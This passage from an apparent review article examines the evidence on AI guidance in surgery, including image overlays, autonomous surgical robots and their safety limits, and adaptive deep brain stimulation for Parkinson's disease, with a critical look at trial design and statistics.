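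The thigh bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, so a rigid registration is enough. The system tracks markers that the surgeon temporarily fixes inside the joint. If a marker slips, the whole model moves with it and still looks sharp. For example, a 2° rotation would displace a point 30 mm away by about 1 mm. An FDA order requires makers of such devices to test accuracy and marker integrity in a realistic model, such as a cadaver or an animal, and to test image quality and delay. The order sets no maximum error and does not require a trial showing that the device improves knee outcomes for patients.

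Soft organs are harder because they change shape. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* describes a comparison of 33 liver operations with an overlay and 212 without. Surgeons had to switch to another approach because they could not find the tumour in six of the operations without the overlay and none of those with it. But at that rate, there would be about a 39% chance of seeing no such case in 33 operations even without the overlay. The overlay operations took about 10% longer, and complications did not change.

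Headsets can put the video and scans in front of the surgeon's eyes. Stryker (2026) announced the first hip arthroscopy with its Apple Vision Pro application in September. The headset adds its own delay. According to *Early applications of apple vision pro in clinical medicine and medical education*, one team measured a delay of about 120 ms in laparoscopic surgery and brought it below 60 ms by lowering the resolution and later upgrading the hardware.

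### Smoke, blood, rare anatomy and hidden tissue

Surgeons most need help when the view is bad, but Cosma and colleagues found that many studies excluded difficult gallbladder operations or included few of them. One early landmark detector, for example, was trained without any images of bleeding or heavy scarring, so there is no reason to expect it to work in those cases.

One possible solution is to clean up the picture first. Heated instruments produce smoke, and *AI-based smoke removal in robotic urooncologic surgery* tested a network that reconstructs each frame from the two before it and the two after. Waiting for the later frames adds a delay of about 67 ms. The network could process only 16 of the 30 frames the camera recorded each second, and some haze remained in dense smoke. Another team used a network to generate a version of the picture without blood, which improved segmentation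 in 99 images from 20 patients. Such a network is risky because it fills the hidden area with what usually lies there, which may not match the patient's anatomy.

Rare anatomy causes the same problem even without smoke or blood. Some people have an extra bile duct, for instance, and a network trained on few such cases may leave it unmarked or mislabel it. Even a perfect network can't mark a duct that is still buried in fat. Surgeons should therefore not treat an unmarked area as safe.

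Too many warnings can also make a system useless. In one study, software that looked for the main bile duct under fluorescent light found it in 465 of the 468 clips that contained it, but also reported it in 25 of the 31 clips that didn't. Its overall accuracy was still 94%, because nearly all the clips contained the duct.

An overlay can also hide tissue. A solid patch of colour may cover a small bleeding vessel, and instruments in front of the camera distorted the outlines in the pituitary operations. Partly to avoid hiding tissue, Khan and colleagues used outlines instead of filled shapes and kept them off the main screen. But the surgeon then has to transfer the boundary from a second monitor to the main picture by eye, which introduces an error that the Dice coefficient doesn't measure.

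### Foundation models and unfamiliar operations

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Starting from such a model is attractive because surgical video is scarce and expensive to label. The London network, for example, derives from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. Vision-language models can also answer written questions about an image.

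*How to Train a Surgeon?* (Maier, 2026) describes SurgKnowBench, which tests how much general-purpose models understand about surgery without surgical training. It combines 11 public datasets, with 376,602 samples from seven procedures, including gallbladder, prostate, pituitary and cataract surgery. The tasks range from recognising instruments to judging the critical view of safety. The benchmark also tests whether models do better with a library of surgical texts and a way to look at images more closely. A general model may have been trained on some of the images, which is a problem for any test on public data.

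Most of the evidence on unfamiliar cases comes from narrower models, and it is not encouraging. One network achieved a near-perfect Dice coefficient of about 0.98 on a public gallbladder dataset but missed large parts of the anatomy in another hospital's images. Its developers had split the dataset by image rather than by patient, so it had probably trained on near-copies of the test images. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* describes a model for robotic prostate surgery that performed poorly on variations absent from its training data. Each model failed within the type of operation it was trained on. Larger models may well transfer better, but showing this convincingly would require leaving one procedure out of training and measuring performance on it at several hospitals.

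### Image accuracy, surgeon behaviour and patient outcomes

Good outlines are useful only if they change what surgeons do. The best recent evidence on this comes from randomised experiments with recorded operations. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) showed 150 surgeons five short clips. Half of the surgeons saw the clips with the ureter (the tube from the kidney to the bladder) or the pancreas highlighted in colour.

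| Clip | Recognised the injury, with AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ureter, routine operation | 40% | 23% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 51% | 28% |
| Pancreas | 77% | 71% |

The difference for the pancreas could easily be due to chance. In the two clips without an injury, the highlighting did not significantly increase false alarms. But at least about half of the surgeons who saw the highlighted ureter still missed the injury, and only about a fifth identified it while it was happening. The surgeons were also looking for injuries, which is easier than noticing one while operating. One author works for the company that makes the software.

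*An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for gallbladder surgery. In a small randomised video experiment, the system raised the share of safe choices about where to cut from 58% to 90%. Such gains depend on the overlay being correct. In another experiment, reported in STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), 19 surgeons accepted 61% of incorrect overlays (43 of 71) and 77% of correct ones.

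Some evidence also comes from real operations. After three hospitals introduced SurgSmart, which scores videos of gallbladder surgery, the quality of the critical view improved for 15 of 18 surgeons. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. In *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence*, hernia operations with live AI were shorter than matched operations without it, and complications did not increase. But the study was not randomised, and matching cannot remove every difference between the groups.

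Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to mid-August 2026 and found no gallbladder study that showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients. A randomised trial in Toronto is testing GoNoGoNet and a second model live. Veeva's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists 10 surgeons and 50 patients. The trial can show whether surgeons reach the critical view more often with AI, but there would probably be no major bile duct injuries among 50 patients, with or without it. A trial would need roughly 16,000 patients in each group to show that software halves a 0.3% injury rate.

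### Analysing tissue samples during surgery

Video shows only the surface of the tissue, and the edge of a brain tumour often looks like healthy brain. Surgeons traditionally send a sample to a pathologist, who freezes, slices and stains it. Stimulated Raman histology skips these steps and produces an image of fresh tissue from the way its molecules scatter laser light. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery*, a neural network classified brain tumour samples from these images within 2.5 minutes and was right in 94.6% of cases, about as often as the traditional method.

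FastGlioma uses the same kind of imaging to estimate whether tumour cells remain at the edge of the cavity after the surgeon has removed the visible tumour. Sturgeon identifies the tumour type from DNA. A small sequencing machine reads fragments of the tumour's DNA, along with chemical tags whose pattern differs between tumour types, and the network classifies the tumour from the fragments read so far. The surgeon can then use the tumour type to help decide how much tissue to remove, since removing more is worth the risk only for some types.

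A delay of a few minutes matters less here than for an overlay, because the sample does not change while the team waits. But the result applies only to the tissue the surgeon took, so a tumour-free sample does not rule out tumour a few millimetres away. If the sample contains tumour, the surgeon has to find the same spot again in a brain that may have shifted since.

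## Giving a robot control of a surgical step

When AI guidance is an outline on a screen, the surgeon makes every movement. Some hospital robots already move without a surgeon's hand guiding them, but they mostly follow a plan the surgeon has approved or move only the camera. Machine-learning software that cuts internal organs seems to have been tested only on animals.

### Levels of autonomy

Reviews usually sort surgical robots into five levels.

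| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots with FDA clearance, 2015–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Robot assistance | Holds or moves instruments as the surgeon directs | Controls it continuously | 42 |
| 2: Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action | Starts and supervises the action | 4 |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for the patient and carries it out | Approves the plan and supervises | 3 |
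| 4: High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure | Rarely intervenes | 0 |
| 5: Full autonomy | Performs surgery alone | Nothing | 0 |

The counts come from Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. The da Vinci robot, whose arms copy the surgeon's hand movements at a console, is at Level 1. AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet, is at Level 2. Of the three robots at Level 3, one mills bone for knee and hip implants, one takes prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, including all three at Level 3.

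Reviewers do not apply the levels consistently. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at Level 4, because the robot removes the bone by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan, but Lee and colleagues put TSolution One, a bone-milling robot, at Level 3. An international technical report avoids some of this confusion by identifying who performs each of four functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists these as generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. With TSolution One, software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the cutting.

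A high level of autonomy does not mean a high risk. A Level 3 robot that harvests hair follicles can do much less damage than a Level 1 robot working next to a major artery.

### Following a plan or following the image

The level also doesn't show whether images change the robot's motion during the step. A bone-milling robot runs a programmed sequence after the surgeon has registered the patient's bone to the plan. This method suits bone because bone keeps its shape, but a 2 mm registration error will shift the whole cavity by 2 mm, however precisely the robot moves.

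The hair-transplant robot ARTAS tracks each follicle with a camera and adjusts when the patient moves. Such a robot can correct for unpredictable movement, but it will move incorrectly if it misreads an image. Robots that operate on soft organs will probably need to work this way too.

### How the guidance loop works

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, give unusually detailed timings for a robot that removed the appendix of live rabbits. One arm held a grasper, and the other held an instrument that cuts with electric current. Its guidance loop had five parts:

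1. **Sensing.** A camera inside the abdomen supplied the picture, which reached the computer about 55 ms late. The system also measured each instrument's rotation, angle and depth.
2. **State estimate.** Software has to work out where the instruments are relative to the tissue and which phase of the operation they are in. The network saw only 0.2 seconds of history, too little to tell the phase, so it needed the phase as a separate input.
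3. **Choice of action.** The network produced a sequence of 16 small movements for each arm, along with the jaw opening and whether to switch on the current. This typically took 24 ms.
4. **Motion.** The controller carried out three of the movements before the network planned again from a new picture. The arms began to respond 85 ms after a command, so the software skipped the start of each sequence, which was already out of date. The speed limit was 50 mm a second.
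5. **Limits and stop.** Each instrument had to pivot around the point where it entered the abdomen, and the system would abort if the shaft strayed more than 5 mm from it. The cutting current had five conditions: a strong enough signal from the network, two requests in a row, closed jaws, an armed system and an operator's safety switch.

Small timing errors can make such a loop fail. In a simulator, Yee and colleagues trained one version of a network on recordings in which the depth readings lagged about a third of a second behind the angle readings. It lifted the tissue in 19% of attempts, compared with 81% for the version with corrected timing. Yet the version trained on the lagged data scored slightly better on the usual offline test, which compares a network's predicted movements with recorded ones.

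The same problem appeared when the team retrained more of the network's image-processing layers. The offline error fell, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strayed too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 runs, but the differences are too large to be chance. Developers therefore need to test the whole control loop while it is running, because a good match to recorded surgery is weak evidence of safety.

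When the network replanned after every movement instead of every third one, the share of runs with such a violation rose from 19% to 69%.

### Maestro, a robot that moves the camera

Moon Surgical's Maestro stands beside the operating table and holds ordinary keyhole instruments in two motorised arms. The surgeon moves an arm by taking hold of the instrument, and the arm keeps the instrument in place when the surgeon lets go. With an optional feature, ScoPilot, the camera arm follows the tip of an instrument the surgeon has chosen. The surgeon still does all the cutting by hand, according to *Integration of a collaborative robotic platform in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*.

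According to the clearance summary that FDA published in March 2025, a network finds the instrument tips in the video, and the software calculates how the camera has moved between images. It then generates a path for the camera arm. The controller limits the arm's speed, acceleration and torque, and duplicate sensors check the position of its joints. Brakes lock the arm if the power fails or the system detects a fault. The software also checks for corrupted video, because a frozen or scrambled picture could send the camera in the wrong direction. Moon Surgical tested the emergency stop and the delay, but the summary gives no figures for either.

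ScoPilot's network does not learn during surgery. Moon Surgical tested it on separate videos that included instrument brands missing from the training data. In June 2025, FDA cleared a plan that lets the company retrain the network and add one new type of instrument, the cautery hook, without applying again for each change. Moon Surgical (2026) announced an update under this plan in June 2026, when its dataset covered more than 3,000 procedures.

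ScoPilot was cleared after Lee and colleagues finished their search, but it would probably count as Level 2, like another robot in their review with automated camera control. The risk is low because the camera does not cut and the surgeon can take hold of it at any time. A wrong movement can still do harm if the surgeon loses sight of the instrument while cutting.

Experience with patients is reassuring but limited. In *Feasibility and Safety Study of the Use of a New Robot (Maestro™)*, two surgeons completed all 50 operations with Maestro, and four patients had complications. Two complications were unrelated to the robot, one was attributed to surgical technique, and the fourth, a bile leak, followed a difficult gallbladder operation. Even if the robot caused harm in 2% of operations, there would be a 36% chance of no such case among 50 patients.

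More autonomous camera systems choose the view themselves. The system in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* recognises the phase of the operation and what the surgeon is doing. It controlled the camera throughout complete operations on living tissue. The view was better than with a human assistant, and surgeons reported a lower workload.

### Experiments in which the robot operates

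The main experiments differ in the tissue and in how much people helped.

| System | Tissue | What the robot did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAR (2022) | Four live pigs | Sewed the intestine together | Marked the tissue beforehand |
| SRT-H (2025) | Eight gallbladders removed from pigs | Clipped and cut the duct and artery | Loaded clips and changed tools, but made no corrections |
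| Rabbit appendix robot (2026) | Four live rabbits | Grasped, lifted and cut off the appendix in three | Selected each phase, and did the fourth operation by hand |

According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, STAR (the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot) relied on a special endoscope with 3D and near-infrared imaging to find the markers on the tissue, and engineers wrote the rules for moving from one step to the next. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* says that STAR followed a rigid plan in a highly controlled setting. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites it as an example of shared control, in which the balance of control between surgeon and robot shifts with how certain the system is.

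*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-written rules with two networks that learned from demonstrations. Every three seconds, the first network processes recent video and produces an instruction in words, for example to place the second clip on the left tube. If something has gone wrong, it produces a correction instead, for example to move the right gripper away. The second network turns the instruction and the current images into about two seconds of motion on a da Vinci robot.

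*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders. Two research assistants without clinical backgrounds, trained by a surgical resident, operated the robot. They divided the work into 17 tasks and recorded each one many times, sometimes deliberately starting with an instrument in the wrong place to show how to recover.

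SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had trained on. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. The *SRT-H* project page shows the clip applier missing its target in one case and reaching for both tubes at once in another, until the first network corrected it.

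The first network picked the right correction only about 70% of the time, but it can pick again three seconds later. Although a later correction can't undo a cut, it can fix a badly placed gripper or a clip that has not yet closed.

Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 63%. Long procedures need very reliable steps because one failure can spoil the whole operation. If each of 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time and failures were independent, 16% of operations would include at least one failure.

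The test also left out much of what makes gallbladder surgery dangerous. People had dissected the tissue to reach the critical view of safety before the training recordings, and probably before the tests too, so the robot did not have to uncover the duct and artery itself. A third robot arm held the gallbladder still, and the camera did not move. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. Removed organs do not bleed or move with breathing, although the robot did cope with red dye that imitated blood.

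In a small comparison with one surgeon, SRT-H was about 41% slower. Axel Krieger, who led the work, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran the robot slowly so that people could intervene. He said the next step was live pigs.

The rabbit experiment added living tissue and electric cutting. Yee and colleagues collected the training data by attaching small motion sensors to surgeons' ordinary hand-held instruments. They trained the final network on 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, then tested it on four others.

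In three of these rabbits, the robot went from the first grasp to the final cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position, and an automatic limit stopped it before the network moved anything. All four animals survived the week of observation, and the team found no obvious abnormality.

However, the surgeon had to tell the robot when each phase began. The team had built a network to do this, but its output matched the surgeon's decisions only 25% of the time. The surgeon also placed the instruments before handing over control. The robot operated for 66 seconds in total across the three animals, so the experiment shows that the method can work but provides almost no information about rare failures. Several authors, including the first, list the company Rosota among their affiliations.

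### Stroke robots and microrobots

In August 2026, ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds medical research, announced seven teams for its autonomous surgery programme. It will spend up to $175.3 million over five years, depending on whether the teams meet their milestones. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* notes that FDA's September draft guidance on surgical robots leaves out autonomous systems, and that FDA scheduled a workshop on them for 2–3 December.

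Most of the teams work on stroke. In a thrombectomy, a doctor guides a thin tube through the arteries to the brain and pulls out the clot. ARPA-H says that only about 12% of the Americans who need this treatment receive it, and that half of the population lives more than an hour from an advanced centre. Four teams are building robots to do it:

- Siemens Healthineers is adapting commercial parts, including a robotic catheter drive and ordinary X-ray equipment.
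- Philips is developing a steerable catheter that fluid pressure bends.
- Magnendo moves a magnet outside the artery to steer a wire inside it.
- The University of California, San Diego, is developing a soft robot that grows forward through the artery.

A fifth team, at the software company Kitware, is building a virtual test environment for all four robots and will make it public.

According to ARPA-H's *ARIES*, the Siemens robot starts from a path planned before the procedure and updates its navigation continuously from X-ray images. Two control programs run in parallel, one based on physics and one trained by trial and error. Comparing them could reveal some mistakes, but a misleading X-ray image could cause errors in both.

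The other two teams are building microrobots. Stanford's is an untethered magnetic spiral that breaks up and removes clots. The University of California, Berkeley's is a crawling robot about the size of a small pen cap, meant to take tissue samples from the sinuses and relieve fluid pressure in the brain.

The teams must show autonomous functions on a laboratory bench or in a biological model after two years, and complete autonomous procedures in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after five years. Meeting the programme's final milestone will not show that the robots are safe in living patients.

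### Stopping distance and motion limits

A supervisor can prevent an injury only if the robot stops before it reaches the tissue at risk. The distance the robot travels after a problem arises is roughly its speed multiplied by the total delay. Suppose a tool moves at 5 mm a second. The surgeon takes 0.5 seconds to notice a problem and 0.4 seconds to press the stop button, and the arm takes another 0.1 seconds to stop. The tool then travels about 5 mm, more than the width of the subthalamic nucleus.

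| Speed | Who or what stops the tool | Total delay | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 mm/s | Surgeon | 1 s | 5 mm |
| 1 mm/s | Surgeon | 1 s | 1 mm |
| 5 mm/s | Automatic stop | 0.2 s | 1 mm |
| 50 mm/s | Surgeon | 1 s | 50 mm |
| 50 mm/s | Automatic stop | 0.2 s | 10 mm |

The last two rows use the speed limit from the rabbit experiment, although the instruments may have moved more slowly near tissue. The delays are invented, and one second may be too short for a surgeon who has been watching for several minutes and lost track of what the robot is doing.

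Slower motion shortens the distance in proportion and needs no extra sensors. It also makes the operation longer, and a heated instrument that moves slowly delivers more heat to each spot.

A force limit restricts how hard the tool can push, so it can stop a blunt instrument soon after it meets something firm, without waiting for the surgeon to react. But brain tissue offers little resistance, and a blade or an electric current can cut with almost no force. If the system estimates force from the motors, friction where the instrument enters the body can hide a light contact.

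A forbidden zone is a region that the software keeps the tool out of. Its boundary must be far enough from the protected structure to allow for the tool's stopping distance and position error. At 5 mm a second with a position error of 2 mm, the margin in this example would be 3 mm with an automatic stop and 7 mm if the surgeon had to stop the tool. In gallbladder surgery, margins that wide could cover the tissue the robot has to cut. The zone must also move with the organ, or it will soon be in the wrong place.

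Automatic stops react faster than people, but they respond only to what they measure. The 5 mm limit in the rabbit experiment protects the abdominal wall from an instrument that pushes sideways. It would not stop the robot from burning the wrong structure, because the shaft could stay centred in its entry point while the robot did so.

Stopping the robot is also not always safe. A camera arm can lock in place, but a locked arm that is gripping tissue may tear it when the patient breathes, and a half-cut artery keeps bleeding. Designers therefore have to decide for each step whether the robot should hold on, let go or pull back. Someone also has to be able to finish the operation. This is a particular problem for stroke robots, because the hospitals that need them most have no specialist who could take over.

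## Letting an implanted stimulator adjust itself

Unlike a surgical robot, an adaptive stimulator works with no clinician in the room, so much depends on how a clinician programs it beforehand.

### Choosing the contact and the current

Software can shorten the manual testing described earlier by suggesting where to begin.

Some programs use images to choose a contact. They find each contact on the scan taken after surgery, align that scan with the MRI and pick the contact nearest to the spot where stimulation usually works. Neighbouring contacts can be only 2 mm apart, so a 2 mm alignment error may lead the program to pick the wrong one. *Comparative evaluation of standardized imaging-guided contact selection for subthalamic deep brain stimulation* (Brandt, Piotrowsky and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised, double-blind crossover trial of this approach.

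Other programs use recorded signals, since the beta rhythm tends to be strongest in the part of the STN where stimulation works best. Medtronic's Percept stimulator can record from the implanted contacts, and its Electrode Identifier uses the recordings to suggest which contacts to try. Clinicians can switch this feature on wirelessly in a Percept that is already implanted, according to Medtech Insight's *Medtronic Launches World's First Real-Time Self-Adjusting Deep Brain Stimulation In Europe*. Medtronic claims the feature saves time, but a shorter session doesn't necessarily produce better settings.

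Recordings made too soon after surgery can mislead because inserting the lead temporarily weakens the beta rhythm. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) suggests waiting about four weeks. It also cites studies in which patients successfully guided the programming by rating how they felt.

### From brain signal to current

Constant DBS delivers the same current all day, but the patient's need for it changes because each dose of levodopa wears off after a few hours. A current that suits the patient when the drug has worn off can be too strong when the drug peaks, and cause dyskinesia (involuntary twisting or jerking movements). Adaptive DBS is meant to raise the current as the drug wears off and lower it as the next dose takes effect. It usually relies on beta power, the strength of the beta rhythm. Beta power tends to be high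 when the patient is slow and stiff, and both levodopa and stimulation reduce it.

Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe how the Percept does this:

1. **Record.** The implant measures the local field potential 250 times a second, through the same lead that delivers the current.
2. **Filter.** It keeps a band 5 cycles a second wide around the patient's own strongest rhythm, which the clinician has picked from between 8 and 30 cycles a second.
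3. **Estimate the power.** A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, gives the power in that band. The implant averages it every 100 ms.
4. **Compare.** The power must stay above or below a threshold for a set time before anything happens, so that a brief disturbance has no effect. This time is 0.2–0.5 seconds in the fast mode and 1.2–2 seconds in the slow one.
5. **Change the current.** The fast mode moves it from one limit to the other in a quarter of a second. By default, the slow mode takes 2.5 minutes to raise it and 5 minutes to lower it.
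6. **Stay within limits.** The current never leaves the range that the clinician has set for that patient.

The lower limit matters because some earlier experiments let the current fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned. Clinicians now set this limit to the lowest current that still controls the patient's symptoms.

The fast mode uses one threshold, T:

- If beta power is above T, raise the current to the upper limit.
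- If beta power is below T, lower it to the lower limit.

The slow mode uses two thresholds, T₁ and T₂, with T₁ the lower:

- If beta power is above T₂, raise the current gradually.
- If it is between T₁ and T₂, leave the current where it is.
- If it is below T₁, lower the current gradually.

The fast mode is meant to cut short bursts of beta activity that last more than half a second. The slow mode follows the rise and fall of medication over hours.

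In this example with invented numbers, the current limits are 1.7 and 2.3 mA. The two thresholds are 600 and 1,000 in the device's own units, and the single threshold is 800. At the default speeds, the slow mode raises the current by 0.24 mA a minute and lowers it by 0.12 mA a minute.

| Minutes | Beta power | Two-threshold rule | Current at the end, two thresholds | Current at the end, one threshold |
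| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | 500 | Lower (already at the limit) | 1.70 mA | 1.70 mA |
| 2–4 | 900 | Hold | 1.70 mA | 2.30 mA |
| 4–6 | 1,200 | Raise | 2.18 mA | 2.30 mA |
| 6–8 | 900 | Hold | 2.18 mA | 2.30 mA |
| 8–10 | 1,100 | Raise, up to the limit | 2.30 mA | 2.30 mA |
| 10–13 | 500 | Lower | 1.94 mA | 1.70 mA |
| 13–15 | 700 | Hold | 1.94 mA | 1.70 mA |

With two thresholds, the current depends on what happened earlier as well as on the present signal. At a beta power of 900, the current is 1.70 mA in the second row but 2.18 mA in the fourth.

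The clinician sets the Percept's thresholds, limits and speeds, and they stay the same until someone changes them, so neither rule is a learned model. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe one- and two-threshold rules as typical of current adaptive systems, and treat machine learning mainly as a way to improve future ones.

### ADAPT-PD, the largest trial

Medtronic's ADAPT-PD trial tested both modes at home (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*). It enrolled 68 patients in the US, Canada and Europe who were already stable on constant DBS, 51 with leads in the STN and 17 with leads in the internal globus pallidus.

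Patients spent a month on their usual settings, and clinicians then tuned the adaptive modes in visits over up to two months. Patients next spent 30 days in each mode they tolerated, in random order. They knew they had moved from constant to adaptive DBS, but not which adaptive mode they were in.

The main outcome was "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, the hours when patients recorded in a diary that their symptoms were well controlled. The trial would succeed if at least half of the patients did about as well as on constant DBS. The researchers afterwards added a limit that counted a patient as a success if they lost less than two hours of this time a day. By that limit, 91% of patients succeeded with two thresholds and 79% with one. This test is lenient, since a patient could lose an hour and three quarters of good time every day and still count as a success.

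Koeglsperger and colleagues report that patients gained an average of about 1.4 hours of good time a day, mostly in the two-threshold mode, and Medtronic reports an average gain of 0.6 hours for the one-threshold mode. But individual results varied widely. With two thresholds, 22 patients had more good time than on constant DBS and 13 had less. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six. With one threshold, 13 patients did better and 16 did worse.

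Koeglsperger and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the ADAPT-PD methods paper or the Berlin study below, point out that reprogramming constant DBS probably brings gains of a similar size. This seriously weakens the comparison, because the patients had weeks of careful tuning before the adaptive phase but kept their old settings in the constant phase. Some of the gain may come from the extra attention or from patients' hopes for the new mode.

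The results also apply only to the 45 of 68 patients who reached the evaluation. Eleven of the 68 had no usable signal at screening, six of them because of artefacts. Of the 45, 30 tolerated both modes. Nearly all of the 45 chose to stay on adaptive DBS, but patients were almost as likely to choose a mode in which they had less good time as one in which they had more. They may value something the diary does not record, such as fewer sudden changes, or the diaries may be too noisy to rank the modes for one person. Quality-of-life scores did not change.

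All but one of the side effects of stimulation resolved during the tuning phase, and the device caused no serious harm during the ten-month follow-up. The trial had no group on constant DBS over the same period, so it cannot show whether adaptive DBS causes fewer side effects.

The energy saving was small. The one-threshold mode delivered 15% less electrical energy than constant DBS, and the two-threshold mode did not clearly differ from constant DBS (Koeglsperger and colleagues report savings of 13% and 11%). An earlier meta-analysis of 19 studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, had estimated the saving at about 55%. Recording and analysing the signal can raise power use by up to about 15%, which could cancel the saving.

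The FDA approved Medtronic's system in late February 2025, according to Scientific American's *New Form of Parkinson's Treatment Uses Real-Time Deep-Brain Stimulation*. Parkinson's disease was still the only US-approved use of adaptive DBS in April 2026, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*.

### Smaller trials and a blinded one under way

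The best-known evidence that adaptive DBS can work better than constant DBS comes from only four men. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2024) first looked for a signal that tracked each man's remaining symptoms. The signal they expected to use was no longer detectable during stimulation, according to NIH's *Self-adjusting brain pacemaker may help reduce Parkinson's disease symptoms* (2024). They chose gamma activity instead, a faster rhythm (60–90 cycles a second) that synchronizes with the stimulation pulses and is stronger when levodopa is working.

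The men then went home for a month, and the stimulators switched at random between constant and adaptive DBS every two to seven days. Adaptive DBS roughly halved the time each man spent with his most bothersome symptom. Nobody told them which treatment was on, but three of the four could often guess correctly. NIH attributes this to the improvement in their symptoms, but once patients can guess, their expectations can also affect what they report.

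Oehrn and colleagues used the data to choose which signal to use for each patient, and NIH describes the system as using machine learning to adjust stimulation after months of training. It is unclear from the published summaries whether the implant kept learning at home or applied a rule that the team had fitted beforehand. A rule fitted beforehand would be much easier to test, because it would not change between visits.

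Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, tested the commercial two-threshold mode in eight patients in Berlin. Average well-being, which patients rated at home on their phones or on questionnaires, rose from 5.9 to 6.7 points. The improvement was statistically significant for three individual patients. Six patients stayed on adaptive DBS, one switched back because of persistent trouble with walking, and one dropped out during programming because the visits were too burdensome. Patients needed about eight visits on average, and one needed 13. They knew which mode they were in, so the ratings may partly reflect their expectations.

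Walking is a harder problem. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a system that responded to the length of beta bursts and improved walking and freezing, but no more than constant DBS did. Two papers from June 2026 describe stimulation that responds to the movement itself. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Balakid and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised feasibility trial of stimulation that follows the rhythm of individual steps. *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* (Scafa, de Seta and colleagues, 2026) describes stimulation that adjusts when the patient walks. The researchers recorded signals in 35 people and tested the stimulation in four. According to Stimulating Brains' *Making DBS Respond to Everyday Movement*, the tests were brief and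 supervised, and some people walked better with more current and others with less. A single rule such as "more current when walking" would therefore have made some of them worse.

A larger blinded comparison has only just begun. The Italian company Newronika makes a rival system, AlphaDBS, and Newronika (2026) announced in July that the latest version had received the European CE mark. Its pivotal US trial, ADVENT, is recruiting patients who are about to have their first DBS surgery. Newronika's *Investigating Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Management (ADVENT)* plans for 72 patients, who will try adaptive and constant DBS in random order without knowing which is on. It excludes people with cognitive impairment, current major psychiatric illness or a need for repeated MRI scans. On 30 September, Newronika (2026) announced that the first participant had received the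 implant. Each patient spends three months in the first mode before switching, so results are unlikely before 2028. (The company withdrew an earlier, open-label trial with the same short name.)

### Similar loops for epilepsy and pain

Other fields have used stimulators that respond to the body for longer. In responsive stimulation for epilepsy, electrodes are placed where seizures start, and the implant delivers a short burst of pulses when it detects abnormal activity. In the pivotal trial of NeuroPace's RNS System, seizures fell more in patients whose implants were stimulating than in those whose implants only recorded.

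Closed-loop spinal cord stimulation treats chronic pain. The distance between the electrode and the spinal cord changes whenever the patient bends or coughs, so a constant current can become too weak or unpleasantly strong. The closed-loop implant measures how strongly the nerve fibres respond to each pulse and adjusts the strength of the next one. In the randomised, double-blind Evoke trial, back and leg pain fell by at least half in more patients with closed-loop stimulation than with constant stimulation.

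Automatic adjustment is easier in spinal cord stimulation than in adaptive DBS because the spinal stimulator measures the direct effect of its own pulse, whereas adaptive DBS relies on beta power, which is only an indirect sign of the patient's condition.

### How the loop fails

Movement and heartbeat can contaminate the signal. In one of Busch and colleagues' patients, walking raised the measured beta power mainly through artefact, and the current rose with it. For this patient, the team used the signal from the less affected side of the brain, lowered the upper limit and made the stimulator wait 3.6 seconds before responding. Dyskinesia can also produce artefact that looks like high beta power, which raises the current and makes the dyskinesia worse. Four of the eight patients had dyskinesia during tuning even though the current was following the signal as intended.

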